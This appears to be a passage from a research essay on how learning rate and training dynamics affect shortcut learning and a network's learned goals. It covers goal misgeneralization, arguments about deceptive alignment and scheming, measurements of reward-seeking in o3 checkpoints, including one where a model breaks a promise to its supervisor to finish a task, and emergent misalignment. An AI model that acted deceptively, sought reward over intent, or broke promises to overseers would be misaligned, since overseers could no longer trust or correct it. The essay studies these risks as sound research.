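Suppose 5 images in a two-class batch of 200 contradict the shortcut. If the network's scores favour the shortcut's class by 1 on every image, these 5 images contribute 10% of the loss. If the network multiplies its scores by 5, they contribute 95%. Their share of the total gradient with respect to the scores rises from 7% to 79%, which is enough for them to dominate the update.

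Across learning rates, the contradicting images' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with test accuracy. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because a large learning rate could raise both separately. Giving extra weight to hard examples, which directly imitates the proposed mechanism, worked nearly as well as a large learning rate on Colored MNIST but not on MNIST-CIFAR. Confident mistakes are therefore probably part of the explanation, but something else seems to contribute on harder images.

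Networks trained at larger learning rates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet relied less on the background, according to a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. This extends the finding to standard datasets, but the evidence is less direct because nobody has labelled their shortcuts.

### Counterexamples and wrong labels

A network that relies on sky to recognise planes confidently predicts "plane" for both a bird against a blue sky and a plane mislabelled "bird". With cross-entropy, both examples produce large gradients. The same mechanism can therefore weaken a shortcut in Barsbey and colleagues' data and favour wrong labels in Kwag and colleagues' data. Large steps help when most confident mistakes are on valid counterexamples, and they can hurt when most are on mislabelled examples.

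The random-displacement control suggests that the effect of large steps also depends on whether the examples' gradients add up. Those of counterexamples to one shortcut usually do, because the examples share the feature that determines the label, whereas the gradients from randomly wrong labels point in many directions and mostly cancel. Kwag and colleagues' mislabelled images were typical cars marked as trucks and typical trucks marked as cars, which is a consistent error. With ten classes, mislabelled images still produced about 25% of the gradient norm but only 3% of the alignment with the sharpest direction. Large steps should therefore favour systematic labelling errors more than random ones, although none of these studies has tested this directly.

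Networks can also favour wrong labels for reasons that do not involve the edge of stability. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers memorized the wrong answers before they fitted the correct ones. The paper attributes this to the larger gradient that a wrong label can produce in full-batch training.

Batch noise may partly explain why the two studies differ. In a theoretical model, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives a preference for shortcuts under full-batch training and for the correct features under random batches. Kwag and colleagues used mostly full batches, and Barsbey and colleagues used random ones. But the atypical images still gained the most with batches of 128, so the noise at that batch size did not remove the selection.

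A learning rate can also be too large to give this benefit. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024), Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues trained networks at many fixed learning rates, then continued each run at a small one. Final accuracy was best only when the initial rate was slightly above the largest rate at which training converges. On synthetic data with known features, these initial rates produced networks that relied on a few relevant features. Smaller rates spread learning across all the features at once, and much larger rates made it hard to learn any. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) similarly found that with small steps, the early and middle layers of a deep image network stayed close to their random starting weights.

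These experiments show that the learning rate can change what an image network learns from the same training data. Rosenfeld and Risteski's VGG comparison links this change to the edge of stability, because the two runs clearly separated only after reaching it. Only Kwag and colleagues changed the learning rate when sharpness reached 2/η, and they did so in small networks with few classes. Barsbey and colleagues' experiments include ImageNet and a pre-trained Transformer, but their explanation doesn't involve the stability threshold.

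The learning rate also seems to matter most early in training. Kwag and colleagues split a run into two branches long after the sharpness had levelled off, and the branches ended up similar. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.1 and lowered the rate to 0.001 at different times. Training at the large rate for the first thousand steps, about two passes through the data, gave nearly all of the large rate's benefit.

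## From learned solutions to learned goals

The image networks in those experiments only assign labels. Other trained systems act, for example by playing a game or by writing and running code, and a shortcut can determine what these systems work towards. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

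A system's learned goal is what its behaviour is directed at, on the training data and outside it. The training loss does not always determine this goal. If the coin is at the right-hand end in every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" produce the same moves and reward, so further training on those levels does not distinguish between them.

Levels with the coin elsewhere would expose the learned goal. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a goal that more varied data may never expose. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers intended, which is called "reward-seeking". If the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts like the intended one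 on every new task. Something other than the loss must then determine which of the two models training produces, and the learning rate is one candidate.

### Four premises

The argument that the learning rate influences goals needs four premises:

1. The learning rate changes which solution training reaches.
2. Solutions that differ in sharpness behave differently outside the training data.
3. Some of these differences are differences of goal.
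4. The effect survives small batches, adaptive optimizers, decaying learning rates and later fine-tuning.

The learning rate almost certainly changes the solution. It does so in the exactly solved models, and most of the image networks that Wu and colleagues trained ended with a sharpness close to 2/η.

The link between sharpness and behaviour holds in some cases, such as the tanh neuron, but not in others, such as the two-factor loss. The learning rate may also change behaviour without acting through sharpness, as Barsbey and colleagues propose for shortcuts. It could then still affect goals, but we could not use 2/η to work out which goals it excludes.

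Nobody seems to have shown that the learning rate changes the goal of a practical network. A very small model shows that it is possible in principle. Suppose an agent gives every place in a level a score and walks to the place with the highest one. The score is u₁ times the signal from a coin plus u₂ times the signal from the end wall, and each coefficient is the square of a trained weight. The coin's signal has strength 1 and the wall's has strength 3. In training the two are always together, and the correct score for that place is 4. This is the two-input model from the discussion of generalization, so every perfect fit satisfies u₁ + 3u₂ = 4, and its sharpness is

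4(u₁ + 9u₂) = 16 + 24u₂

When the coin is moved away from the wall, its location scores u₁ and the wall scores 3u₂, so the agent walks to the coin if u₂ is below ⅔, or equivalently if the sharpness is below 32. For η between 0.0625 and 0.125, every stable perfect fit therefore leads the agent to the coin. For η below 0.0625, some stable fits lead it to the wall. Gradient flow from small, equal starting weights ends at one of these fits because the weight on the stronger signal grows faster.

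It is debatable whether two coefficients amount to a goal. If they do, the goal learned in this model has little to do with what the designer wanted. If the coin's signal has strength 3 and the wall's has strength 1, the coin and the wall switch roles but the numbers stay the same, and large learning rates leave only agents that seek the wall.

It is uncertain whether such an effect would survive ordinary training. Small batches and adaptive optimizers change which minima are stable, and Cai and colleagues found no sign of the edge of stability in small-batch language-model training after its early phase. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training and then fine-tune the model on different tasks. However, the selection that Kwag and colleagues found survived random batches, and the benefit that Barsbey and colleagues measured persisted after the large steps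 ended, though both results come from image classifiers.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so every update changes the loss for the next update. The threshold 2/η is derived for a fixed loss, so it applies here only as long as the data change slowly.

### Two policies with zero loss

A hypothetical case makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose a game-playing network has two minima with zero loss. At one it follows policy A and seeks the coin, and at the other it follows policy B and seeks the wall. Their sharpness is 150 and 250:

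| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 150 | 250 |
| Multiplier at η = 0.01 (threshold 200) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Multiplier at η = 0.005 (threshold 400) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

At η = 0.01, gradient descent can settle only at A. Near B, a deviation of 0.001 along the sharpest direction grows past 1 within 20 steps. At η = 0.005, both minima are stable, and the starting point determines which one a run reaches. So the larger learning rate seems to select the coin-seeking goal.

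The table is far from enough to support this conclusion. A run that leaves B could, instead of going to A, end at flatter weights that compute the same function and so still follow policy B, as happens on the two-factor loss. A learning rate rules out a goal only if every setting of the weights that produces the goal is too sharp. This is true in the coin-and-wall model, where every wall-seeking fit has a sharpness of at least 32, but nobody has calculated such a lower limit for a goal in a large network.

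Rescaling the layers can also reverse which policy the learning rate excludes. If rescaling raises the sharpness of A from 150 to 300, a learning rate of 0.0075, with a threshold of 267, excludes A and permits B, although neither policy has changed. The goal that the designers intended also need not correspond to the flatter minimum. I assumed that it did when I gave A the lower sharpness.

A run that has settled at A stays there when η drops to 0.005 because A is stable at both learning rates, even though the drop makes B stable again. If a run has not settled before the drop, progressive sharpening can then move it into regions that the larger learning rate had kept it out of.

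### Deceptive alignment in two scenarios

Path dependence, the degree to which a model's final behaviour depends on the details of its training run, determines how long an early influence on a goal lasts. If path dependence is high, developers can influence the result by intervening early, and the results of a test halfway through training are likely to remain valid. But two laboratories that follow almost the same recipe may get models with different goals. If path dependence is low, the data and the general biases of the training method determine the result, and later training may erase whatever developers found in an early test.

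In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses this distinction to ask how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned model. Such a model has a goal its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that training leaves it able to pursue that goal later. Hubinger compares it with a model that values the intended goal directly and one that tries to find out what its developers want and do it. He assumes training is varied enough that all three models fully understand the intended goal and behave identically until deployment.

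In Hubinger's high path-dependence scenario, the outcome depends on how quickly each step improves performance. A model starts with rough proxies for the intended goal, such as moving right. Correcting them brings smaller and smaller gains, so the model probably learns how its training works before its proxies are accurate. Its knowledge of what its developers want is then more accurate than its proxies. Hubinger argues that the easiest way to close this gap is to extend a proxy into the indefinite future. A model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible, forever, has a reason to do whatever training rewards now. Any long-term goal then produces the same good behaviour, so training no longer corrects the goal.

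In the low path-dependence scenario, training reaches much the same solution whichever path it takes, and it favors simple solutions. A model that values a complicated intended goal has to store a description of that goal (or of where to find it), whereas a deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal. The deceptive model needs extra reasoning before it acts, so a preference for fast computation would make it less likely. Hubinger doubts that this preference is strong, because in his example the smallest networks that fit the training data generalize worst.

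He concludes that deception is the default in both scenarios. When asked for numbers, he roughly estimated 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments without limit, and 70% for language modelling. In reply, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called Hubinger's 60% estimate for an existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment "quite implausible". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones.

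Neither scenario is based on measurements of goals, and critics have questioned steps in both. In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk points out that a deceptive model also needs an accurate representation of the training objective, because it has to act on that objective. A model that values the objective could refer to the same representation, so its goal need not be more complicated. Kirk also doubts that a gap between knowledge and proxies would develop. A model learns about the objective largely because this knowledge improves its actions, so the proxies should improve too. This seems to me a serious problem for the simplicity argument, which assumes that the complexity of the goal is what distinguishes the three models.

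In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith focuses on the path training takes to a goal. He worries that because so many goals would motivate deception, the nearest goal that earns full reward may be a deceptive one. Similarly, if a town has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, the one nearest to your house is probably Chinese. But training has already moved the model towards something close to the intended goal, so that goal is near too. And if the model is a collection of habits focused on the current task, redirecting them all towards the distant future would take many changes.

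His other objection is that gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve the reward, rather than searching for distant goals. A model that cares about coins in the present game would have to earn slightly more reward when it cares about them for slightly longer, and it is unclear why it would.

A large learning rate does not remove this objection. A finite step can jump over a barrier, as on the double well, so large steps allow jumps between distant solutions. But the gradient at the start of the step sets its direction and contains no information about the far side of the barrier, so these jumps are not directed towards goals that earn more reward.

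Large steps matter more for Hubinger's claim that training stops changing a deceptive model's goal. He makes an exception for regularization, and self-stabilization acts as a kind of regularization. It pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, even along directions in which the loss is constant. If two long-term goals give the same loss at different sharpness and a zero-loss path connects them, an oscillating run could drift from one goal to the other. The drift would stop when the oscillation stopped, for instance after a drop in the learning rate. I infer this from the equations and know of no experiment that has observed it.

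### What the dynamics imply for path dependence

Fractal basins and a stable average path seem to favour opposite scenarios, but neither fits its scenario exactly:

| If training has | A tiny early change | A different start or learning rate | A test halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| fractal basins | can change the solution | can change the solution | is informative only after the run has settled |
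| a stable average path | has little effect | can change the solution | is usually informative |
| one destination for all paths | has no lasting effect | has no lasting effect | can miss later changes |

Fractal basins point towards high path dependence if the minima on either side of the boundary behave differently. High path dependence usually makes it easier to predict from a model during training where the run will end, but this isn't possible during the chaotic transient. The perturbed ResNet copies are closer to Hubinger's first scenario because they were sensitive mainly early in training, so a test made after that period has a good chance of remaining valid.

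A stable average path means only that small disturbances fade. Training runs from two starting points can each follow a stable path and end at different goals, which is still high path dependence. Hubinger's second scenario requires the paths to converge on the same behaviour, and the tests of the central flow did not measure whether they do.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* gives evidence of a predictable path in a setting closer to current practice. In 13 language models, the dominant part of the weight changes during reinforcement learning evolved linearly, so early checkpoints predicted later ones. Extrapolating from a short early stretch of training preserved over 96% of the reasoning performance. A goal could still depend on the small remainder of the changes, which would hardly affect this measure.

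Path dependence can also arise without chaos or large steps. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the model's habits before reinforcement learning shape the outcome. Suppose a model uses strategy P in 20% of its attempts and strategy Q in 10%, and fails in the rest. Both strategies earn the same reward. In the simplest case, with one adjustable score for each option, exact gradients and tiny steps, each strategy's score rises in proportion to how often the model already uses it. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, the model uses P 92.5% of the time and Q 6.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from two to one to about fourteen to one. If P and Q reflect different goals, the starting model largely determines which goal prevails, and the learning rate has no effect here.

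### Experiments on learned goals

The experiment closest to the stability argument concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues showed that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if training penalizes changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, it learned the general misbehaviour. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and perturbing it raised the loss less.

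Resistance to perturbation is related to flatness, but it is not the same as a low top eigenvalue. If it is a fair guide to flatness, the flatter solution was the more broadly misaligned one, which is direct evidence against assuming that models at flat minima have better goals. But the comparison was between two kinds of solution, not between learning rates.

Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the developer's leadership prefers honesty. In the second, these preferences are swapped. If the first copy favours finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is following the grader. The documents need to give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because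 a model trained only on documents about the grader may infer that users want the same thing.

They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and can finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
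|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps differences comparable near 0% and 100%. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, at four checkpoints and on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, leadership and a fictional law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to all the documents it had read.

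This is good evidence that what a model's behaviour tracks can change during training, at least on coding tasks. The increase was small or uncertain in some tests, and may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open language model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This does not refute the o3 result, because the models and their training differ in many ways. The o3 comparison cannot isolate the effect of the learning rate, because later checkpoints from the same run have also had more training and more experience with graders.

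Other researchers are studying which pressures cause such changes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework that splits the change in how common a trait is into the effects of separate training pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives the same result. Reward-seeking can gain from rewards in every environment, whereas a habit that suits one environment gains only from rewards earned there. With enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at first.

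*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to estimate such changes between checkpoints. Let s be the trait score of an output and w the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The average trait level then changes by

Cov(w, s) + E[w·Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, and the other term measures changes in the score of the same output. Suppose 20% of outputs have a trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.5 and that of the others by 0.875. The share with the trait rises from 20% to 30%, an increase of 0.1, which equals the covariance. The result is the same whether the trait caused the reward or only occurred alongside what did.

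The equation holds for steps of any size, so researchers could use it to look for an effect of the learning rate. When steps are small, halving η and doubling the number of steps should leave the total change in a trait almost the same. A difference that persists after averaging over random batches would come from the finite size of the steps.

None of the comparisons above changes the learning rate alone, so the premise about goals has not been tested directly. A first test could use the coin game, which takes little compute. One could train agents with the coin always at the right-hand end and split each run when it first reaches the edge of stability, keeping η in one branch and halving it in the other. Once both branches earn full reward, one would move the coin. Repeating this with a brighter coin and a fainter wall would show whether agents prefer the intended goal or whichever signal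 gives the flatter solution. If the coin-and-wall model is a good guide, large steps should favour the weaker signal in both versions. Lowering the learning rate in both branches and then fine-tuning them on a new game would test whether any difference lasts.
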